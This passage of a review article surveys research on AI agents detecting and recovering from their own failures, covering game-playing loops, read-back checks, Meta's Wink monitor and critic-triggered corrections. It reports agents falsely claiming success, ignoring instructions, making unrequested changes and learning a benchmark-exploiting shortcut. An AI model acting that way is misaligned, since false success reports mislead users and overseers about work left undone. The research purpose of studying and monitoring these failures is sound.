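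The adapter may also have helped Astra keep correct beliefs. In the standard setup, Astra later abandoned 55 of the 221 rules it had correctly recognised (25%), compared with 4 of 132 (3%) with the adapter. The adapter's public records show less of the model's thinking, so some changes of mind may have gone unseen. Still, a difference this large within one model is a reason for caution when comparing generations. If Opus 4.7 had played Pokémon with the software from early 2025, for example, its improvement might have looked much smaller.

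### Learning from one game to the next

ARC-AGI-3 records show whether a player recovers during a game, but not whether it avoids the same mistake next time. Guo, Ju and colleagues tested this in *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026), using three games that each have a tempting bad move. In Othello, for example, beginners like to flip as many discs as possible, which often leaves them with few good moves later. In CircleCat, the player places walls to stop a cat from reaching the edge of the board, and beginners put them right next to the cat. The researchers scored how often players avoided the tempting move when another was clearly better, along with more specific skills.

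The 32 people each played one of the games at least 11 times. All 12 Four in a Row players chose the best column more often in their last three games than in their first three. By the same comparison, 10 of the 11 Othello players made better decisions in critical positions, but only 7 got better at keeping moves available, which could easily be chance. Better choices brought few extra wins. The median win rate rose from 0% to 10% in Four in a Row and didn't change in the other two games.

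Four agent designs that learn by writing notes about their own experience played the same games, and the analysis covers 75 games for each. Their gains were irregular and often disappeared. One agent's notes for CircleCat already included advice to close gaps shared by several of the cat's shortest escape routes. But in game 50, the agent waited until the cat was one step from the edge, and the cat escaped. The agent then added more advice, which lengthened its notes by 11%. In game 51, it waited too long again, and the cat escaped through the same square.

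An Othello agent came even closer to the right answer. It used ReasoningBank, the memory system whose instructions Nakayashiki borrowed for the experiment on unlucky failures. Near the end of game 51, it wrote that the important question was which move would let it keep playing. It then ran out of legal moves twice and lost 25–11. It had lost the previous game 24–12 in the same way. Its later notes described the final collapse, but not the earlier moves that had caused it.

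Guo and colleagues conclude that such agents learn to talk about strategy more readily than they learn to apply it. But an agent that can't work out what the board will look like after a move would give the same impression, and better notes won't fix that. Some of these agents did have this problem. In one game of Four in a Row, an agent announced that its next move would win, but the game continued and the agent lost.

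The paper also doesn't name the language models inside the agents, so its result is weak evidence about the most capable ones. The result does show that an agent can accumulate notes over 50 games and still repeat the previous game's mistake.

### Is there a trend?

The evidence supports one trend, which is that newer Claude models get out of visible loops much faster than older ones. Two earlier findings are consistent with this. Training models to think before they answer stopped their past errors from causing new ones, and successive Claude models became less overconfident about short programming tasks. But the GPT and Llama families did not become less overconfident, and the improvement in loops comes from single runs with changing software.

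The natural way to test whether more capable agents miss fewer of their own failures is to give successive models the same tasks and scaffold and count their false claims of success. Pokémon milestones and vending-machine balances can't replace that count, because a model can finish the game or earn a record profit despite many unnoticed failures. Similarly, the winning ARC-AGI-3 runs succeeded despite mistaken beliefs that the agents never corrected.

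Advani's figures for customer-service tasks do count false claims, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking's rate was about six times that of GPT-5.2, though both models are recent and capable. The even newer models that Nakayashiki tested differed just as widely in how often their own lessons misled them. These comparisons show that a recent model can still be prone to false success, but they don't show whether the rate is falling within each model family.

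## What helps an agent recognise a failure and change course?

Developers can add checks, corrections and better records to existing agents, but each helps only if it fixes the step that went wrong. Checking the destination folder would probably have helped Gemini CLI. Claude would not have benefited from another simulation, because it had read the first one correctly and still submitted the compound it had just ruled out.

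### Checking the state after each action

The most direct way to help an agent notice a failure is to run the read-after-write check that Gemini CLI skipped after every attempted change. The surrounding software can run this check automatically, so that it still happens when an agent is confident in its action and might otherwise skip it.

Checks take time, so they aren't always worthwhile. Suppose an action fails silently with probability *q*, a check takes one call, and catching the failure at once saves *L* calls. On average, the check saves more calls than it uses if *qL* is greater than 1. If one action in a hundred fails silently, the check is worthwhile only if a missed failure would waste more than 100 calls. Few actions on temporary files meet that condition, but moving somebody's only copy of their work easily does.

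Reading back a change may also miss an error. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Koul and colleagues, 2026) reports counts from ordinary runs on two benchmarks. On AppWorld, all 72 database changes that returned a success message had taken effect, so reading them back would have caught no failures. On AgentCE-Bench, an agent fills in a plan, such as a week of meals, by finding the right value for each slot. In 393 of the 1,074 runs that agents declared finished (37%), the plan contained a wrong value that a tool had confirmed as set.

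In those 393 runs, the tool carried out a mistaken request from the agent. A useful check would have had to compare the plan with the task's requirements, which is harder than confirming that a command worked.

### Which failures feedback repairs

In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) ran nearly 900,000 attempts on nine benchmarks with four models, changing one part of the system at a time. One change added error messages and tool results to the context and allowed up to three retries.

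The researchers sorted the runs that Qwen3.5-9B had failed without this feedback by whether the record contained a visible sign of an error, such as a tool error or an answer in the wrong format. The table shows the percentage of these failures that became successes with feedback.

| Benchmark | Visible sign of an error | No visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 76.9 | 1.3 |
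| Hotpot Context (questions that combine several passages) | 63.5 | 1.8 |
| Hotpot FullWiki (the same, but the agent has to search) | 24.2 | 1.5 |
| SpreadsheetBench (editing spreadsheets) | 21.5 | 17.4 |

The two groups contain different kinds of mistake, so the differences don't prove that a visible sign would make a silent failure repairable. On SQuAD, 98.7% of the repairs fixed answers that broke the format rules, which is an easy mistake to correct. The retries may also have helped without the error messages, since the study didn't test the two separately.

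The model often failed to repair errors even when they were visible. On programming tasks, 70–76% of runs exposed an error, but the model repaired at most 2% of them. The test results lacked the detail needed to show how to fix them. On spreadsheets, the model fixed about two thirds of the errors it responded to, but only about a fifth of those runs ended with a correct workbook.

In one benchmark about following procedures, the agent made a payment although a condition for it had not been met. No tool raised an error, so the feedback contained no sign of the mistake. Written instructions that included the missing check raised the score by 13 to 15 points, about the same with and without feedback.

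Asking the model to revise its work without new information helped much less. It roughly doubled token use but raised the score by five points or more in only 7 of 96 comparisons.

### Correction by a second model

A second model can watch the agent and step in when something seems wrong. *Wink* (Nanda, Maddila et al., 2026) describes such a system, which Meta uses with its coding agents. At regular intervals, a model reads the record of the run so far and looks for ignored instructions, unrequested changes, loops and repeated tool failures. It found at least one of these in 29% of about 43,000 runs. When Wink finds a problem, it adds guidance to the agent's context, such as telling it to stop rereading a file that hasn't changed.

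Agents recovered in 91% of the 5,194 runs where Wink gave one correction, and in 79% of the 5,360 runs where it gave several. A language model judged whether each agent had recovered, which required that the misbehaviour did not return within 15 steps and that the agent made clear progress. An agent that recovered could still fail the task afterwards.

The way the researchers sorted the runs also inflates the 91% figure. An agent that ignores its first correction is likely to get a second, which moves its run into the other group. The rate for both groups together is 85%. Some of these agents would have recovered without guidance, and Nanda and colleagues saw cases where the agent had already recovered before the guidance arrived.

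Comparisons with a control group show smaller effects. When Wink monitored without giving guidance, it found misbehaviour in 18.6% of its checks, compared with 15.1% when it also gave guidance. Meta then ran a 15-day trial with Wink switched on for half of the live traffic. With Wink, 5.07% of tool calls failed, compared with 5.29% without it. Sessions with Wink also used 5.3% fewer tokens, and engineers intervened 4.2% less often.

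These averages include the many sessions in which Wink had nothing to correct, so the effect on the sessions it did correct must have been larger. The trial is good evidence that the guidance saved some effort, but the researchers don't report whether the finished code was correct more often.

### When a correction does more harm than good

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues found in *The Intervention Paradox* (2026) that corrections triggered by an apparently accurate model can make an agent perform much worse. They trained a small critic model to predict from each step whether a run would fail, and it achieved an AUROC of 0.94 on recorded runs. In live runs, when the critic's predicted probability of failure exceeded 60%, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again or added a warning to the agent's context.

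On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, undoing actions cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to 38%. Warnings caused a slightly larger drop. Two other models lost between 0 and 7 points.

Nearly all the harm came from corrections at the first two steps, in runs that were about to succeed. Typically, the agent already had the right answer, took the correction as a sign that the answer was wrong, and began an unnecessary search. The search led to more corrections, and the agent often did not return to its original answer.

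Whether corrections pay depends on three rates:

- *p* is the share of runs that fail without corrections.
- *r* is the share of those failures that corrections turn into successes.
- *d* is the share of successful runs that corrections turn into failures.

The change in the success rate is

*pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*,

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*).

In a pilot on ALFWorld's household tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of its runs. Corrections rescued 12% of the failed runs but disrupted 56% of the successful ones. Because failures were so common, corrections still raised the success rate by about 4.5 percentage points, gaining 0.89 × 0.12 ≈ 10.7 points and losing 0.11 × 0.56 ≈ 6.2. In the full test, the best method raised the agent's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

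If the agent had failed only 40% of the time, with the same two rates, corrections would have gained 4.8 points and lost 33.6. The gains and losses would be equal if the agent failed 82% of the time.

Chance also inflates both rates. The researchers compared each corrected run with a separate uncorrected one, and an agent that solves a task half the time will often succeed in one run and fail in the other by chance. These differences cancel out on average in the net change. The disruption rate is also very uncertain, because the pilot's percentages are consistent with 150 runs and only 16 successes, nine of which the corrections would have disrupted.

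#### Was the critic accurate in live runs?

Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the main problem is how agents respond to corrections, not how well the critic predicts failure. Another possible explanation is that the critic was less accurate in live use than on recorded steps. On HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B succeeded 57% of the time without corrections, 51% with the critic and 49% when corrections came equally often but at random steps. A critic that reliably picked out failing runs should have beaten random timing by more. The critic's high AUROC was based on many recorded steps, but these came from only 21 tasks.

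The researchers estimate that even a perfect critic would have raised success on HotPotQA by only 4 to 8 points. Running the agent twice and always choosing the better result would have gained 7 to 11 points without interrupting either run. But that requires a perfect judge of finished runs, and the model judges that Advani tested were poor at recognising false success.

Wink probably disrupts agents less than this critic does. It reacts to misbehaviour that has already occurred, such as a loop, so it should be less likely to interrupt an agent that is about to answer correctly. It also tells the agent what to do instead. But more detailed guidance isn't always safer. When Vasudev and colleagues replaced the standard warning with a specific explanation, Qwen's success rate rose from 50% to 54%, while MiniMax's fell from 37% to 25%. Wink's 91% covers only recoveries, so it doesn't measure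 how many good runs the system disrupted.

### Keeping several explanations in memory

An agent that notices a failure can still record the wrong cause. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online service, API X, that times out several times. An ordinary memory stores only the conclusion "API X failed", although the service may just have been limiting the number of requests.

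Their alternative, BeliefMem, stores several explanations with a probability for each, and the agent sees them together when it looks up the service. When new evidence supports an explanation, its probability changes according to

*p* ← 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*),

where *s* is the strength of the evidence, between 0 and 1. The probability can never exceed 0.99. If "API X is down" starts at 0.70, another timeout with a strength of 0.5 raises it to 0.85. If the service then answers a request, BeliefMem adds "API X works" at a value between 0.7 and 0.9 and cuts the old explanation to 0.25.

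The cut to 0.25 is the same however much evidence came before it, so a single success can outweigh ten timeouts, and the next timeout can reverse the order again. Liao and colleagues criticise ordinary memories for flipping like this. Their own memory also flips, but it keeps the losing explanation visible. The stored numbers are not true probabilities, since a language model supplies them and they needn't add up to one.

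On ALFWorld, an agent solved 59.9% of tasks with BeliefMem, 54.0% with the best competing memory and 22.4% with no memory. When the researchers planted false conclusions, BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many as a memory that kept one conclusion at a time. This test is closer than the task scores to the problem of an agent learning a wrong lesson, although the agent had not written the false conclusions itself.

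It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from storing probabilities. The researchers report that the success rate fell to 28.7% when they replaced BeliefMem's entries with ordinary ones. But the best competing system, which also stores ordinary entries, reached 54.0%, so the replacement probably removed something besides the probabilities.

Seeing a second explanation doesn't make a greedy agent test it, so an agent with BeliefMem would still need something like Thompson sampling.

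### When cleaning the record backfires

Removing past mistakes from the context can help, because models tend to repeat them. Sinha and colleagues found that cutting out old answers helped ordinary models keep a running total. This may not carry over to agents, whose mistakes often have lasting effects outside the context, unlike the wrong answers in that task.

Pakhomov and colleagues tested this with 319 unfinished AgentCE-Bench runs in which an agent had entered a wrong value. They prepared four versions of each record, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continued the work from each one. The wrong value was still in the plan every time. These are the percentages of the next few unfinished slots, usually including the wrong one, that ended up correct:

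- 50% with the original record.
- 44% with the mistake rewritten, so that the agent seemed to have entered the correct value.
- 51% with the original record and a note that contained no useful information.
- 66% with the original record and a note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value.

The rewritten record showed the right value, but it also implied that the slot needed no more work, so an agent that believed the record had no reason to look at that slot again. This can't explain the whole loss, because about two thirds of it came from other slots.

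The truthful note helped mainly by supplying the answer. In a further test, the full note improved results by 16.5 points over the original record, and a note with only the correct value improved them by 11.7. A note that pointed out the mistake without correcting it had no clear effect. A real monitoring system will often detect only that something is wrong, so it may achieve much less than the 66% suggests.

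In a second experiment, on AppWorld, the researchers waited until an agent had changed a database. They then either kept or removed the change and, independently, either kept the success message or replaced it with an error. The table shows how often the next agent completed the whole task.

| Message in the record | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
|---|---|---|
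| Success | 28% | 49% |
| Failure | 45% | 38% |

In both columns, agents did better with the true message. They often didn't redo the missing change after a false success message, and sometimes made the same change twice after a false error. In tasks where the change added a new entry, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs after a false error and in 4% after a true success message.

The two messages differed in more than whether they were true. The error also stated explicitly that no data had changed, which may account for part of the effect. Still, the effect of the message depended on the database in the expected direction in six of eight models, by the study's stricter statistical standard.

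Removing a mistake from the record is therefore reasonable if its effects are gone, either because it never changed anything or because the software has restored the earlier state. If the effects remain, the mistaken step may be the agent's only clue to them. (The researchers rewrote mistakes as successes and did not test simply deleting them, which might do less harm.)

### Training an agent to forecast its own failure

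An agent's beliefs about itself need updating too. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained an agent to state, with every action, its confidence *c* that the whole attempt would succeed. After the attempt, each statement earned a reward of

1 − (*c* − *Y*)²,

where *Y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The best strategy under this rule is to state the true probability. If attempts succeed 20% of the time, an agent that always states 0.2 earns 0.84 on average, while one that always states 0.9 earns only 0.35. The training used GRPO, which already requires several attempts at each task, so the outcomes cost nothing extra.

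The main test used Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld. Calibration error, the typical gap between stated confidence and success rate, fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the reward. Much of this improvement required only that the agent lower its stated confidence, which averaged 0.48 even though only about 6% of its steps belonged to successful attempts. An agent that always stated 0.06 would have had almost no calibration error, even if it couldn't tell a good attempt from a bad one.

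In the first three steps, the AUROC of the trained agent's confidence rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. But when Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, there was no clear improvement on ALFWorld. The agent had learned to recognise tasks it would probably fail, often before it saw the result of its first action, but not to notice when the current attempt was going badly.

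The first ability helps an agent decide whether to accept a task or hand it to a person. It might have helped the models that kept accepting contracts they couldn't fulfil. An agent needs the second ability to change course during a task. There was some sign of this ability in TextWorld, a set of text games. Confidence separated good attempts from bad ones better during the first three steps, but the improvement disappeared over the whole attempt.

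The study also didn't test whether agents act on their forecasts. Training left the success rate on ALFWorld at about 20%, so better forecasts alone did not lead to better decisions. (Telling a reviewing model to look for bugs also improves calibration, and requires no training.)

### Why lessons from experience stall

Jin and colleagues also tested whether agents can write better instructions for themselves. They used two methods that turn an agent's own runs into a "skill", a set of written instructions for later tasks. One method revised a short skill written by a person, but the revised version was no better than the original on five of seven benchmarks.

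Some of these skills contained lessons that didn't generalise. In a mathematics benchmark, one answer option happened to be correct whenever it appeared, and the revised skill included an instruction to choose it. Qwen's accuracy rose from 11% to 72% on the 53 questions with that option but fell from 53% to 44% on the other 71. Another skill, developed with Qwen, cut GPT-5.6-sol's score on Hotpot Context from 62% to 14%. It made the model fill the answer field with a worksheet, even though the response usually contained the correct answer.

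Missing knowledge was a more basic obstacle. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, Qwen answered 5.0% of questions correctly. A skill containing facts from its own training examples raised this to 6.3%. Another skill, which had the model ask for facts it couldn't recall, cut the number of wrong answers from 263 to 45 but didn't increase the number of correct ones. Answering each request with passages from relevant sources raised accuracy to 60%, and supplying passages with every question raised it to 72%.

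The skill with the missing payment check is a counterexample, because one of the two methods developed it from the agent's own runs. But that method also received a score for each run. The payment raised no error, so the scores probably exposed the problem. If so, this success also relied on information from outside the agent.

### Choosing what to try next

Once an agent accepts that its approach has failed, it can repeat the attempt, check the current state or hand over to another agent. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared these three responses on 12 command-line tasks that an earlier agent had left in a failed state. Three versions of GPT-5.6 each tried every response eight times on each task, for 864 attempts in total.

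Researchers often run such a comparison twice and trust the result if the same response wins both times. For the version called Luna, two comparisons with one attempt per response agreed 85.4% of the time, yet the responses chosen this way succeeded in only 1.4% of new attempts. Whenever the comparisons agreed, all three responses had tied by failing in both.

Agreement can also hide a low success rate when one response clearly wins. Suppose one response works 90% of the time and another 80%. In a single trial of each, only the first succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and only the second with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. If the rates are 20% and 10%, the probabilities are the same, since 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. A researcher who records only the winners can't tell these cases apart, however many trials there are.

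The low success rates are weak evidence about how well the model recovers from failure, because it didn't follow the test's protocol in 487 of the 864 attempts, and only 364 attempts reached the program that checks the result. Better instructions might have changed the outcome considerably.

A second set of experiments used planning tasks on which the models succeeded more often. Xu and colleagues tried each response once, picked the one that seemed to work best and tested it on new attempts. In all six groups of runs, this did 1 to 7 percentage points worse than always checking the current state. Most of the differences could be due to chance, but there was no evidence that the trials were worth running.

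An agent can't reliably detect a small advantage by trying each response once. Telling a 60% success rate from a 50% one takes about 400 attempts at each response, by a standard calculation. An agent can't run that many in the middle of a task, so it needs a sensible default, and checking the state first is a good candidate. Developers can collect the evidence across many tasks.

Larger differences are much easier to find. Jin and colleagues ran Qwen and a stronger model on 20 tasks from each benchmark, then switched to the stronger model only on the benchmarks where it scored higher. This approach averaged 57.4 and cost 36% less than always using GPT-5.6-sol, which averaged 53.5. The stronger model was not the better choice on every benchmark.

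Jin and colleagues replayed failed runs with a different skill, more feedback or a stronger model. In about 60% of the comparisons, no single change led to success. An agent in that position needs to report the failure accurately, rather than falsely claim success, so that a person can take over.
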